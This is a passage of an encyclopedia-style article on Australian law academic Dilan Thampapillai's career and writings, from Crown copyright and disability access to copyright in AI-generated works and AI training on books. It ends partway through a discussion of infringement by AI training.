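# Dilan Thampapillai: career and writings on copyright and artificial intelligence

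## Education, academic posts and the copyright law involved

Dilan Thampapillai is an Australian legal academic who works on copyright and contract law. He became Dean of Law at the University of Wollongong in September 2023, after posts at the Australian National University (ANU) and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Other professors have been acting as dean there since at least April 2026. His writing on artificial intelligence addresses whether work made by an AI system should have copyright, and whether a company infringes copyright when it trains such a system on other people's books.

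### Degrees and early career

Thampapillai has a Master of Laws from Cornell University and a PhD from the University of Melbourne, according to the University of Wollongong's announcement, *Dr Dilan Thampapillai appointed as Dean of Law at UOW*. The university gave no dates for the degrees and no title for the doctoral thesis. A Master of Laws normally requires an earlier law degree, so he almost certainly has one, but Wollongong doesn't name it in the announcement or in his staff biography. Neither lists any legal practice or government work.

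The same University of Wollongong biography credits him with more than eighteen years in higher education. If that count dates from 2024, the latest year the biography mentions, he started in 2006 or earlier. His first post was probably at Victoria University in Melbourne. The university's online repository page, *Thampapillai, Dilan*, lists six of his works from 2005 to 2015. This alone doesn't prove he worked there, because repositories also include works that staff wrote with outsiders, and the 2015 item is a co-written textbook published when he was already at ANU. But he was the only author of *Crown Copyright* (2007), an article on the government's special position in copyright law, which the repository files under the School of Law. A note in *A Legal Framework for Copyright in the Australian Academic Sector*, a 2008 book chapter he wrote with six others, also gives his affiliation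 as "VU". He therefore likely held a post at Victoria University around 2007 and 2008, but its rank and exact dates are unknown.

The evidence that Thampapillai held a post at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane is much weaker. It rests on a report he wrote with six others about open access, the practice of putting research online for anyone to read free of charge. *Creating a legal framework for copyright management of open access* (Fitzgerald, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2006) set out the copyright rules that universities would need for it. The publisher was a QUT research project called Open Access to Knowledge Law, as Open Access News recorded in *Advancing OA in Australia* (2006) on the day of the report's release. Thampapillai may have been employed by the project or contributed from elsewhere, since joint authorship is consistent with either. When the same seven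 authors turned the report into the 2008 chapter, his affiliation was the Melbourne one.

### ANU, Cambridge and UNSW

Thampapillai's career is better documented from 2014. Until 2021 he was a senior lecturer at the ANU College of Law in Canberra, a rank between lecturer and associate professor in the Australian system. In *Who Is the Crown for the Purposes of the Copyright Act 1968* (2020), he returned to the subject of his 2007 article. While at ANU, he also served as deputy chair of a university group on diversity and equity.

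In 2017 he was a visitor at the law faculties of Cambridge and Singapore Management University. He also has a longer-lasting affiliation with Cambridge as a senior research associate of the Intellectual Forum, Jesus College's centre for research and public discussion. The college's *Dr Dilan Thampapillai* lists his main post as associate professor at UNSW in Australia. The college credits him with more than thirty law review articles and book chapters. He has presented his research on AI and copyright at Jesus College and at a colloquium for teachers of intellectual property run by the World Intellectual Property Organization and the World Trade Organization.

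Thampapillai co-chaired the International Economic Law Group of the Australian and New Zealand Society of International Law, a body for academics and practitioners. International economic law covers trade and investment treaties. It also bears on copyright, since one of the World Trade Organization's agreements requires members to meet minimum copyright standards.

From 2020 to 2024 he was also the Australian national administrator of the Philip C. Jessup International Law Moot Court Competition. Teams of law students from around the world argue an invented dispute between two countries in a mock hearing before the International Court of Justice, and national rounds decide which teams go on to the international rounds. He kept the role when he moved from ANU to UNSW and then to Wollongong.

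At UNSW, Thampapillai worked in the Business School, not the law faculty. He was Director of Education at the Centre for Social Impact, which teaches and studies how organisations can address social problems, and then the school's Associate Dean of Postgraduate Programs. The two jobs seem to have overlapped. Wollongong said in 2023 that the directorship came first, but its staff biography calls the directorship his "underlying appointment", which suggests that he kept it on paper when he became associate dean. He was by then an associate professor, according to *Dr Dilan Thampapillai* in UNSW BusinessThink, the Business School's magazine, which also carried his article on a lawsuit by two authors against OpenAI. His start date is not public, but his ANU post ended in 2021 and he was still associate dean when Wollongong announced his appointment, so he can have spent little more than two years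 at UNSW.

### Dean of Law at Wollongong

Wollongong's law school had been without a permanent dean for about a year before Thampapillai's appointment. Niamh Kinchin had been acting dean since 2022, when Trish Mundy left the school to become the university's Chief Integrity Officer, as Smith (2023) reported in *Acting dean of the UOW school of law Dr Kinchin*. The Dean of Law is also Head of School, and reports to the executive dean of the Faculty of Business and Law, who at the time was Colin Picker. In announcing the appointment, the university highlighted Thampapillai's research on how law adapts to new technology, particularly AI.

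The University of Wollongong's *Our people* still listed Thampapillai as professor and dean in November 2024. He was probably still running the school in early October 2025, since the university's job advertisement *Lecturer, Law* (2025), which closed on 8 October, listed him as the contact for applicants' questions. However, the advertisement gave his title as professor, not dean.

Within six months of that date, Cassandra Sharp was acting dean. The University of Wollongong's *UOW Faculty Organisational Chart* (2026) lists her in that role as of 7 April, and her university profile still did in July. By 22 November 2026 the acting dean was Warwick Gullett, a specialist in the law of the sea who had been dean from 2012 to 2016, according to the university's *School of Law* page.

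Contrary to the chart, Thampapillai's staff biography still calls him Dean of Law, as did the Council of Australian Law Deans' directory, *Australian Law Deans*, in August 2026. Both are weak evidence because the biography is undated and the council relies on law schools to report changes. Most likely, Thampapillai stopped acting as dean between October 2025 and April 2026, and Gullett holds the role in December 2026.

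The university's staff lists do not show why he stopped. A university may appoint an acting dean when the permanent one is on leave or when the post is empty. The title "acting" was even less informative than usual at Wollongong that April, because many leaders there held temporary posts. The law school was by then part of a new and larger Faculty of Arts, Society and Business, and six of the seven people who led that faculty or one of its schools were acting or interim.

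### The copyright terms, through one novel

Suppose a woman in Sydney writes a novel. Under Australia's Copyright Act 1968, she does not have to register it. If the work qualifies, protection begins once she has recorded the words on paper or on a disk. Whether copyright exists in a work is the question of *subsistence*, and for a novel it depends largely on two linked requirements. *Authorship* is the legal link between the work and the person who made it. *Originality* means that the text comes from her own intellectual effort and is not copied. Even a formulaic romance meets this requirement, because the book does not have to be good or inventive.

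Copyright gives its owner the sole right to do certain things with the novel, such as reproducing it, publishing it or putting it online. *Infringement* is doing any of these things with the whole book or a substantial part of it, without permission or an exception. A man who photocopies all 300 pages for a friend has reproduced the work and probably infringed copyright. A person can also be liable for authorising someone else's copying. The 2008 chapter that Thampapillai co-wrote gives the example of a university that lets PhD students put their theses online when it knows they have no permission to use the pictures in them.

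Australia's exceptions include *fair dealing*, which lets people use a work without permission if the use is fair and its purpose is on a closed list. Research or study is on the list, so a student's photocopy of one chapter of the novel for an essay is fair under the Act. A student who copied the whole book would have to argue that this was fair, and a court would consider, among other things, whether a copy was on sale at an ordinary price. Parody has been on the list since 2006, so a comedian who rewrites the opening chapter to mock it can borrow a substantial part, as long as the borrowing is fair. A use for a purpose not on the list is not fair dealing, even if it is harmless.

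American *fair use* does not require the copying to fit a listed purpose. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original. The comedian would probably win in either country, and the man with the photocopied novel would probably lose in both. In the United States, however, he could at least argue that his copying was fair without first showing that it served a listed purpose.

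## Research on copyright and contract before AI

The oldest article that Victoria University lists for Thampapillai, from 2005, is about court-ordered medical intervention in pregnancy. His copyright work began soon afterwards, with papers on government ownership, books for blind readers and free access to university research. From 2012 he also wrote books on contract and commercial law.

### Crown copyright

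In Australian law "the Crown" means the government, federal or state. Its copyright has two sources. The older source is the royal prerogative, the rights the monarch held at common law without any Act of Parliament. These rights gave the monarch control over printing certain works, including, in England, statutes and the King James Bible. The newer source is Part VII of the Copyright Act 1968, which makes the government the owner of works produced under its direction or control. Anne Fitzgerald explains in the book chapter *Crown Copyright* that, with few exceptions, the law treats this copyright like anyone else's.

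Section 8A of the *Copyright Act 1968* preserves the prerogative in Australia, but nobody infringes it by doing something that would be lawful if a private person owned the copyright. A student who copies part of a statute for an essay can therefore rely on fair dealing, as she could with a novel. Australian courts have clearly recognised the prerogative over statutes, according to a Canberra Law Review article, *The extent to which the prerogative right of the Crown to print*. The article also discusses harder questions, such as whether one state can enforce its right in another.

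The full title of Thampapillai's 2007 article is *Crown Copyright: The Nature of the Crown and the Prerogative*. Victoria University's repository has neither the abstract nor the text, so the title shows only the article's subject, not his conclusions. His 2020 article is a better guide to his views because he takes a definite position in its abstract.

That article is about who counts as the Crown under Part VII. This matters because Part VII also lets a government use other people's copyright works for its own services without asking first, provided it pays. In 2008 the High Court of Australia held that New South Wales could not use surveyors' plans without fair payment to the surveyors who owned the copyright, as the Queensland legal journal Hearsay reported in *Copyright Agency Limited v State of New South Wales*. Nobody doubted that the state itself was the Crown, but the question could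 arise if a state-owned water company copied an engineer's drawings. If the company is the Crown, it can copy them now and settle the price later; otherwise it needs the engineer's permission, which she can refuse.

Thampapillai wrote in the abstract that earlier scholarship had not made clear whom the scheme covers, and that it could extend beyond its intended scope because many departments, entities and agents might claim its benefits. He argued for a limited reading of Part VII and an amendment to restrict its use in trade or commerce. The call for an amendment suggests he doubted that courts could exclude government businesses through interpretation alone.

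His proposal is clearly attractive where a government body competes with private firms that have to ask permission. It would be harder to apply to the water company, which charges its customers but also provides a public service. The proposal is also fairly modest, because in the abstract Thampapillai leaves the scheme in place for ordinary government work. The Ergas Committee, a government-appointed review of intellectual property and competition, had attacked the idea that the Crown should own copyright at all, as Wong (2016) noted in *The Government and Copyright*, a review of a book on the subject.

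### Electronic books for blind readers

Blind people in Australia could get books in braille or on tape, but by 2008 they increasingly relied on electronic text, which is lighter to carry than braille and much faster to navigate than a recording. Suzor, Harpur and Thampapillai (2008), in *Digital copyright and disability discrimination*, pointed out that Australia had no scheme for giving blind people a wide range of electronic books, even as sighted people were using digital text more and more.

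Australia already had a statutory licence, a permission that the Act itself grants on set conditions, for institutions that help people with print disabilities. This seemed to allow an online library, but the 2008 paper found that nobody had built one and that institutions rarely used the licence for electronic text. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the government on changing the law, reported both findings in *Problems with existing arrangements* (2013). The 2008 paper gave the complexity of the legislation as one possible reason. By contrast, the United States had an online repository and Canada was developing one. The American library, Bookshare, relied on the Chafee Amendment, a 1990s change to copyright law that let authorised bodies copy published books into accessible formats. The ALRC noted that Australians could join Bookshare but could not get every book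 in it.

The ALRC described how these complex rules worked in practice. Before making each copy, an institution had to check whether it could buy an accessible version, even of a frequently requested book that no publisher was ever likely to release in the right format. The Australian Copyright Council, which advises on copyright, thought this requirement made it effectively impossible to put accessible books online. Libraries that scanned a book under a separate exception had to destroy the scan after a single use. The ALRC and Suzor and colleagues both discussed another difficulty, the digital locks that publishers put on files to prevent copying. A blind woman who had paid for an electronic book could not lawfully remove the lock, even if it stopped her screen reader from reading the text aloud. Fair dealing would help her only if she was reading for research or study, not for pleasure.

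Suzor and colleagues proposed a scheme to give blind people access to digital versions of print, aiming for access close to that of sighted readers. They based it on Australia's legislation, treaty obligations and social values, and concluded that there was a "moral imperative" to create it. This is a weaker claim than saying that a blind reader could demand such a scheme in court, though it may have been the realistic one to make.

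The Australian Publishers Association told the ALRC that audio, large-print and braille editions were becoming easier to buy, which would reduce the need for new law. But Harpur and Suzor (2013) wrote in *Copyright Protections and Disability Rights*, a follow-up without Thampapillai, that people with print disabilities could get less than 7% of the world's books in a format they could read, and less than 1% in developing countries. The ALRC agreed with the 2008 paper on the central point, tentatively concluding in *An illustrative purpose of access for people with disability* that the government should reform the licence to allow an Australian online repository.

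Parliament changed the disability provisions in December 2017. According to the Copyright Agency's *People with Disabilities*, the first step is still to check whether the book is on sale in the required format, so part of the old burden remains.

### Open access to research

Thampapillai co-wrote the 2008 chapter on open access with Brian Fitzgerald, Anne Fitzgerald, Mark Perry, Scott Kiel-Chisholm, Erin Driscoll and Jessica Coates. The seven did not say who wrote which part, so its arguments are attributed to all of them equally.

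They began from the fact that putting an article online doesn't settle what readers may do with it. If no licence is attached, a lecturer can read the article but can't be sure that she may print thirty copies for her class. With a standard open licence, such as one from the non-profit Creative Commons, she would know in advance. However, only the rights holder can grant a licence, and academics often sign their whole copyright over to a journal. An author who then posts her own article without the publisher's permission infringes copyright.

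Fitzgerald and colleagues traced the rights through seven legal relationships, from the funder's agreement with the researcher to the repository's terms for its readers. They thought earlier writers had concentrated too much on the contract between author and publisher. Their most practical suggestion was that universities require staff to grant the university the rights a repository needs before transferring copyright to anyone else, so that a later deal with a publisher would not keep the article out of the repository.

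The deposit figures were fairly strong evidence for requiring academics to deposit their work, even though most already said they liked open access. Arthur Sale, who surveyed Australian repositories, found that no university with a voluntary policy collected much more than 15% of its government-reported research. The Queensland University of Technology, which had required deposit since 2003, collected an estimated 60% in 2005 and 80% in 2006. Several of the chapter's contributors worked there or on its open access project, so they had some reason to like the result, but the American evidence supported the same conclusion. When the National Institutes of Health, a large funder of medical research, only asked its researchers to deposit their papers, fewer than 5% did so. It made deposit compulsory in 2008.

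Theses raised the most difficult legal question. A doctoral student can often rely on fair dealing when she includes someone else's photograph in order to criticise it, but it was unclear whether the university could rely on the same exception when it put her thesis online. Fitzgerald and colleagues argued that it could, because research includes telling people the results, and a university that distributes a thesis is therefore taking part in the student's research. They drew on a Canadian Supreme Court decision that library staff who photocopied legal materials for lawyers were copying for the purpose of research, because the copying was a necessary part of the research process.

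They also noted that nobody had challenged the shops that copied theses for students in the days of paper, and found it odd that the same activity should be less secure online when the law was supposed to be neutral between technologies. This is a good point about policy, but the lack of a lawsuit doesn't prove that the old copying was lawful. They did not rely on the argument too heavily, and advised universities to have students keep a table of all third-party material from the first day of their candidature, and to ask for permission where doubt remained.

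In 2002 the Full Federal Court held that a telephone directory could have copyright because of the labour that went into compiling it. The chapter therefore describes Australia's standard of originality as considerably lower than other countries'. That description is now out of date, because Australian courts began moving away from the 2002 approach in 2009.

### Contract law and the unpublished book

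The textbooks are for students and, unlike the articles, mostly explain settled law. Thampapillai wrote *Contract Law: Text and Cases* (2012) with Vivi Tan and Claudio Bozzi for Oxford University Press. The three then wrote *Australian Commercial Law* (2015) with A. Matthew for Cambridge University Press. LexisNexis published the third edition of the contract book, by Thampapillai and Bruce (2021). This edition contains commentary, extracts from leading cases, review questions and practice problems.

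His only known monograph on contract law, *Risk and Obligation in a Time of Pandemics: Black Swan Contracts*, has not appeared. A "black swan" is a rare event that few people saw coming. The publisher is Hart, an imprint of Bloomsbury. Booksellers have repeatedly moved the date back. A New Zealand library supplier listed a 160-page hardback for 4 April 2024, while the law bookseller Wildy lists the hardback for May 2028 and the paperback for October 2029. Wildy's paperback page also mentions a "Hardback in 2023", which is probably left over from an earlier plan, since both hardback listings give later dates. Neither Hart nor Thampapillai seems to have explained the delay.

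Jesus College describes the book as a study of contractual exploitation during the pandemic. The publisher's description is broader. It asks whether contract law was fit for the crisis, and says that to keep its legitimacy the law must realign around five objectives:

- meeting the reasonable expectations of honest people
- preventing windfall gains
- keeping obligations within their stated or defined boundaries
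- separating legitimate self-interest from exploitation
- protecting people against the harm of broken promises that were solemn and repeated

For example, a couple might have paid in advance for a wedding venue in April 2020, just before a lockdown made the wedding illegal. If the owner kept all the money and provided nothing, he might have a windfall. If he had repeatedly promised a refund and the couple booked another venue because of that, the last objective would apply too. But the objectives can also conflict. If the contract plainly put the risk of cancellation on the couple, keeping obligations within their stated boundaries would favour the owner. The book's description doesn't rank the five objectives, though Thampapillai's ranking is the main thing a reader would want from the book.

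Australian law already serves some of these aims. Courts can set aside a bargain when one side has unconscionably exploited the other's special disadvantage, and can hold people to promises that others have reasonably relied on. The case for a fundamental realignment therefore depends on showing that these doctrines failed during the pandemic.

English courts, at least, did not realign contract law. Mitchell (2024), in *What does Covid-19 teach us about English contract law?*, found that the emerging cases kept to certainty and freedom of contract, and expected the pandemic to have minimal effect on how the law develops. Thampapillai was writing about what the law should do, so this doesn't refute him, but it makes his warning about legitimacy harder to sustain unless he can show that people lost confidence in contract law because it stayed the same.

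### What carries over to the AI work

Thampapillai does not appear to have published an account of how this research led him to AI. Jesus College lists contract, AI and copyright as his areas of expertise but does not connect them. The closest he came to a general statement in his early work is the 2008 passage on neutrality between technologies, which he wrote with six co-authors and which is about theses.

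Any further connection between this research and his work on AI is an inference. The clearest similarity is between who counts as the Crown and who counts as an author, a question he took up in his first articles on AI. Both questions concern a legal category that Parliament wrote with certain actors in mind and that others now want to use. The argument about theses also resembles the dispute over AI training, because in both cases an institution copies works on a large scale and the legal question is whether an exception written for individual readers can cover the copying.

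The two 2008 papers do not imply that he would side with AI companies. Blind readers needed copies because they could not read most books in any other way, and universities wanted to distribute research that the public had largely paid for. A company that copies novels to build a commercial product has neither justification. If anything, the 2020 article on the Crown suggests the opposite, since he wanted to keep a special copyright privilege out of trade and commerce.

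When Thampapillai wrote about two authors' lawsuit against OpenAI in 2023, he stressed that they had to prove potential economic loss, according to the summary in UNSW BusinessThink. That test concerns what the authors could lose, regardless of how much OpenAI gained. This limits the parallel with the contract book, even though an author could easily describe an AI company's profits from her novels as a windfall.

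## Whether work made by AI should have copyright

Thampapillai was writing about AI by 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He favours changing copyright law to deal with works that AI systems make, though the abstracts of his articles leave open who should own those works.

### How he came to the subject

Thampapillai's first dated article on AI is *If Value Then Right? Copyright and Works of Non-human Authorship*, published in the Australian Intellectual Property Journal in 2019. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence: From the Statute of Anne to the Statute of Android?*, published in Intellectual Property Forum, may be older, but ANU's repository gives no year for it. The repository mainly holds work by the university's own staff, so he probably wrote it between 2014 and 2021. The Statute of Anne was the British law of 1710 that first gave authors, and not just printers, a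 right over their books. The title hints at a change of similar size for AI, but it is phrased as a question, and the repository has no abstract to show how he answered it.

The date of his paper at the colloquium for intellectual property teachers is also uncertain. Jesus College, Cambridge mentions the paper without a year or a title. He may have presented it at the June 2018 colloquium in Geneva. One participant's account, FloraIP's *Sights and Synopsis of the 15th WIPO* (2018), describes thirty delegates from 28 countries, including Australia, and presentations on intellectual property protection for AI. But she doesn't name the Australian, and the colloquium was also held in many other years.

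Thampapillai does not seem to have given a personal reason for taking up AI. He came closest in the opening of the 2019 abstract, where he wrote that copyright law "must eventually decide" how to respond to systems capable of mimicking human authors. "Eventually" was a fair word in 2019, when the best-known text generator, OpenAI's GPT-2, struggled to keep a story coherent for more than a page or so.

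### Australia's human-author rule

Australian courts do not recognise copyright in a literary work that has no human author. The main case is *Telstra v Phone Directories* (2010). Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, had won the 2002 directory case because of the labour it put into its telephone directories, but it lost this one. According to the law firm Corrs' *Artificial intelligence and copyright*, the Federal Court found that the directories were "not the result of human authorship" but computer generated, and that the people involved had not contributed "independent intellectual effort". The Full Federal Court dismissed Telstra's appeal the same year.

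Telstra's staff had done plenty of work, but they were collecting names and numbers, which are facts, and nobody can own a fact. Copyright could have protected the form in which the directory presented those facts, but software had produced that form. *Robot writers and angry authors*, from the legal publisher Chambers, explains that the staff's minor corrections made no material difference to it. Chambers applies the same reasoning to books written entirely by AI. Training and tuning the model would not make anyone the author of its output, and neither would edits that leave the text substantially unchanged.

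The court was looking for a person who had shaped the expression, so its reasoning carries over fairly easily to work made by AI, even though a telephone book is a poor comparison for a novel and the software in the case did nothing like what a language model does. Another law firm's guide, Mallesons' *AI Guides*, treats it as clear that there is no copyright without a human author, and says that Australia has no specific law on who owns computer-generated works.

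Lawyers criticised this position well before generative AI. *The vanishing author in computer-generated works*, a study of the Australian cases, found that much computer-produced output might be "authorless", and objected that the courts were applying an idea of authorship that predated computers. It called on judges to read authorship more broadly, and on Parliament to legislate if the judges would not.

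In Britain and New Zealand, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. Australia's Copyright Act uses nearly the same words to identify the maker of a film, so the idea would not be new to it. But it is unclear from those words whether the person who made the arrangements is the company that built the AI system or the customer who typed the request. Corrs preferred the company, reasoning that the customer contributes so little. That seems a bad reason to choose the company, which did not ask for the story and may never learn that it exists.

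### The 2019 argument for reform

Thampapillai turned the phrase "if value, then right" into a question. Intellectual property scholars use the phrase, usually critically, for the assumption that anything worth money should have an owner. Facts and very old novels are valuable too, but everyone is free to use them.

In the abstract he conceded that any move to accommodate AI would create "profound doctrinal and philosophical tensions". He did not list them there, but the Copyright Act contains many examples. An author has to be an Australian citizen or resident, or qualify through a treaty or the place of publication, and an AI system has no nationality. Copyright in a novel normally lasts for seventy years after the author's death, but an AI system has no date of death. Only individuals have moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author, and they cannot sell them.

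The philosophical tension is mostly about incentives. If copyright is meant to encourage people to write, it is hard to see why a machine should benefit, since it needs no encouragement. One reply is that the right would go to a person or a company, and they do respond to money. That is a reason to give someone the right, but it does not settle who should hold it.

Thampapillai nevertheless saw "sound reasons" to go ahead with reform. He warned that without it, copyright law could be superseded or impede progress.

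The warning about progress looks weak so far, as does Corrs's similar fear that investors would avoid creative AI if anybody could copy its output. Companies have invested heavily in generative AI, including in the United States, where the output of a machine working alone has no copyright. They sell access to their systems, which they can do without owning the output. The lack of copyright would matter more to a publisher who wanted to sell AI-written novels.

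The warning that the law could be superseded has held up better. *Is authorship inherently anthropocentric?*, a commentary on the American litigation, describes contract law as increasingly shaping the market value of AI output in the absence of legislation. A studio and its client can agree on who may use an AI-made image and at what price, whether or not the image has copyright. But a contract binds only the people who made it, so if a stranger copies the image from the client's website, the studio has no agreement to enforce against him. As a contract scholar, Thampapillai was well placed to write about that gap, but neither of his dated abstracts mentions it.

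### Graded protection

By May 2023, millions of people were using ChatGPT. That month, Thampapillai and Andrew Ray published *A House with Two Masters?* in the Australian Intellectual Property Journal. They thought the debate had focused too much on whether copyright should cover AI works, and asked what would happen to originality if it did.

At present, a text gets the full set of rights under copyright if it is original and none if it isn't. Thampapillai and Ray argued that originality would still matter if Parliament extended copyright to works that no person had written. Courts would use it to decide "which level of protection a work may enjoy" after the work had already qualified for copyright.

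The argument is conditional, so someone could accept all of it and still think that AI works should stay outside copyright. The paper is short, at nine pages, and its abstract does not specify how many levels there would be or what rights would go with each.

British law already has a version of this idea. It protects a computer-generated work for fifty years from the year it was made, compared with the author's lifetime plus seventy years for a novel. Nobody has the moral right to be named as the author of a computer-generated work. Other scholars have proposed different divisions. *Three Obstacles to AI-Generated Content Copyrightability* (He, 2026) cites Haochen Sun's plan to create a special right for AI works with a human contribution and leave the rest free for anyone to use, and Ana Ramalho's suggestion of a limited right for whoever disseminates an AI creation. Thampapillai and Ray's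 approach is distinctive because it keeps the grading within copyright and uses an existing doctrine to do it.

He teaches law in Hong Kong and opposes protecting all AI output indiscriminately, partly because users would get a windfall for work they had not really done. He also worries about wider effects, including less variety in art and people handing over their thinking to machines. A graded scheme only partly answers the windfall objection, because users would still get small windfalls and AI can produce a very large number of them.

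### An illustration with two stories

The following example does not come from Thampapillai's articles. Maya asks an AI system for a 3,000-word ghost story set in a Tasmanian lighthouse and posts the result unchanged. Tom takes the same text and, over a month, cuts half of it, changes the narrator, invents a new ending and rewrites nearly every sentence.

Under Australia's current rule, Maya's story almost certainly has no copyright, so a magazine could print it without asking or paying her. Tom very probably has copyright in his version for his lifetime plus seventy years. But if the magazine took only two paragraphs that he had left as the machine produced them, he would struggle to show that it had copied anything of his.

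Now suppose Parliament adopts two levels of protection. The lower level lasts for a fixed number of years and forbids only word-for-word copying, and the upper level is ordinary copyright. Maya could stop the magazine from reprinting her story, but not from publishing a new one with the same plot. Tom's position would be roughly the same as before, except that his two untouched paragraphs would have some added protection.

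So nearly all the practical effect is on stories like Maya's, and the case for protecting hers is weak. She spent a minute on it and would have made it without any legal reward. The scheme makes more sense for the many works in between, such as a story whose author tried sixty prompts, kept the best four pages and fixed the dialogue. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a judge has to give that writer full copyright or none, at least for each passage.

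Proof is difficult under either system. Tom can show his drafts, but Maya could claim to have rewritten her story too, and the finished text may not show whether she did. Grading would reduce what she gains by lying, because she would start with some protection. It would also create a new source of dispute, since courts would have to measure how original a work is, while now they mostly ask whether it is original enough.

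### Replies from the same journal issue

Two other articles in that 2023 issue of the Australian Intellectual Property Journal give reasons to doubt that copyright needs such a large change. Daniela Simone, who teaches at Macquarie University, thought the supposed crisis came partly from describing AI as though it were a writer, which overlooks the people who conceive, build and operate it. She examined five legal obstacles those people face in claiming authorship and found that the law on each can be read more flexibly than lawyers commonly admit.

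Simone has some evidence that courts will consider this kind of argument. In *Kogan v Martin* (2019), a dispute over who wrote the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*, the English Court of Appeal relied on her book about collective authorship, according to Macquarie University. The case made English law more generous to people who contribute to a work without being its main writer. But everyone with a claim in *Kogan* was human, and the court had to divide authorship between them. With Maya's story, the doubt is whether anyone contributed enough to be an author, and a generous rule for sharing authorship doesn't help if nobody did. *Kogan* also isn't binding in Australia, whereas *Telstra* binds Australian trial judges.

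Francina Cantatore and William Van Caenegem argued that creativity requires qualities such as autonomy, imagination, reflection and social sensitivity, and that AI art and writing were "currently no more than transformative imitation". They concluded that fear of machines replacing human creativity was overstated.

That claim was about the systems of early 2023, and today's are far more capable. Later research on creativity is mixed. McMaster University's *Is AI more creative than humans?* found that AI models produced "significantly more original" ideas than people did, although one of the researchers, Mohit Bhandari, still rated humans as more creative and put the best models at about the human average. David Cropley, whose study the University of South Australia (2025) publicised, calculated that language models will always produce something average, but the mechanics of one kind of system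 are weak grounds for saying "always".

The more serious problem is that a machine's creativity hardly matters to copyright. Australian law would refuse to protect a brilliant romance written by a computer, even though it protects dull ones written by people. Even if Cantatore and Van Caenegem are completely right about machines, people will still produce AI stories that others want to copy. Their argument mainly affects how soon Parliament needs to act, since the issue is less urgent if AI can only imitate.

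All of them could accept that Tom is an author. They disagree about works with little human input and who should deal with them. Simone would have judges look harder for human authors, which would bring more works under ordinary copyright and leave fewer for Parliament to deal with. Thampapillai wanted law reform, and he and Ray were prepared to consider a system in which some works had no human author. The choice depends mainly on whether any valuable works remain unprotected once courts have read authorship as generously as they reasonably can. If the unprotected works are mostly stories like Maya's, Simone's approach is probably enough. Graded protection becomes much more attractive if businesses come to depend on works that AI makes with almost no supervision.

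### Decisions in the United States and China

American courts have refused copyright to works without a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image with his AI system named as its author. When the Copyright Office refused, he sued in *Thaler v Perlmutter*. The trial judge, Beryl Howell, held that an author has to be human, and reasoned that machines don't respond to the incentives copyright offers. Thaler also argued that he should count as the legal author, as an employer does for an employee's work. Howell rejected this too, according to UCLA's *AI, Copyright Law, and Work-Made-For-Hire*, because without a human creator there was no copyright for him to hold.

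The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025, reading the American statute to require that a human author the work "in the first instance". Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court, which had declined to hear the case by March 2026. That left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. Since Thaler had presented the image as entirely the machine's work, the ruling offers little guidance on people who use AI as one tool among several.

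In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author. A prompt is closer to an idea or an instruction, and the Office found that the same prompt could produce very different results. In his petition, Thaler reasonably objected that a rule against randomness would be disastrous for photographers, who don't control everything in the frame either. But a photographer chooses where to stand and when to press the button, and those choices show in the picture, while someone who prompts for a lighthouse has chosen only the subject.

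The Office divides mixed works into parts. In 2023 it reconsidered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic whose creator had made the images with the AI system Midjourney. It kept the registration for her text and for her selection and arrangement of the pictures, but excluded the pictures themselves. Dividing works this way is the main practical alternative to Thampapillai and Ray's idea, because it deals with mixed works without new levels of protection. It suits a comic, where words and pictures are easy to separate, but would suit Tom's story much less well, because his sentences and the machine's are mixed together.

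Chinese courts have been more willing to protect the user, though not consistently. In *Li v Liu* (2023) the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI image because the user had revised his prompts, adjusted the settings and selected among the results. In later cases over Midjourney images, Chinese courts refused protection because they found too little human intellectual input. Thampapillai thinks China and the United States both require real creative control by a person, but differ in how readily they find it. If so, *Li v Liu* is closer to Simone's position than to his, because the judges found a human author and did not have to grant copyright without one.

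These decisions don't bind Australian courts, and they don't refute Thampapillai, who was writing about what the law should become, but they do show that judges are unlikely to make the change he wanted without legislation. In Australia, *Copyright law in the age of AI* (Thambaiya, Kariyawasam and Talagala, 2025) also argues for legislation. Simone, who sees more room in the existing rules, sits on the federal Attorney-General's expert group on copyright and AI.

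## Whether training AI on books infringes copyright

Thampapillai's journal articles on AI are about the output of AI systems. In July 2023 he wrote about the material used to train them for The Conversation, a website where academics explain their subjects to the public. The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad had just sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. *Training* means adjusting an AI model by running it over large amounts of text, which usually involves copying the text first.

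Thampapillai thought the suit "might well fail" and that a similar claim would probably fail in Australia. American courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI's training was lawful. He was probably right about Australia if the company copies the books overseas, though for a reason he did not give, but probably wrong if it copies them in Australia.

### The argument of the 2023 article

Thampapillai compared OpenAI's program to a person who reads a book, remembers it and later answers a question about it. Nobody would expect the author to sue that person. The "only difference" he saw was that OpenAI was accused of letting its program copy a book to an internal database and train on it.

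Tremblay and Awad's main evidence was that ChatGPT could summarise their novels accurately. They suspected that OpenAI had taken the books from pirate collections known as "shadow libraries", because OpenAI had said in a 2020 paper that 15% of its training data came from two sets of books from the internet. Thampapillai pointed out that Tremblay and Awad had not identified any passages that the summaries reproduced. Copyright protects written expression but not ideas, so it is hard to object to a summary that retells a plot in new words.

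He also thought the authors would have to prove that OpenAI had most likely copied their books and that they were likely to suffer some economic loss. He accepted that copying a book to a database "might be an act of infringement", but doubted that this alone would do the authors much harm. He wrote that "the real danger" was that the software could do some of the things human authors do.

Thampapillai had two more reasons for doubt about Australian law. Copyright law took shape when people did all the copying, so it might be hard to hold a person liable if no person had infringed. The "base problem", however, was that Australia lacked an open-ended rule like fair use and relied instead on fair dealing, which he called fair use's "unwieldy cousin". American courts had used fair use to balance copyright against new technology, as when the Supreme Court let people record television programmes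 at home.

The opening comparison likens the AI system to a reader, which doesn't fit well with the later point about human actors, because that point depends on the system being a machine. The comparison also gives too little attention to the fact that matters most in copyright, which is that a file on a server is legally a copy of the book and a reader's memory is not.

### Copying and economic loss

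Suppose an AI company downloads the Sydney novelist's book to a server in Melbourne and trains a model on it. According to *Do You Copy?* (Wojciechowski and Simone, 2025), she would have to prove that the company copied all or a substantial part of the book, and that its copy derives from hers.

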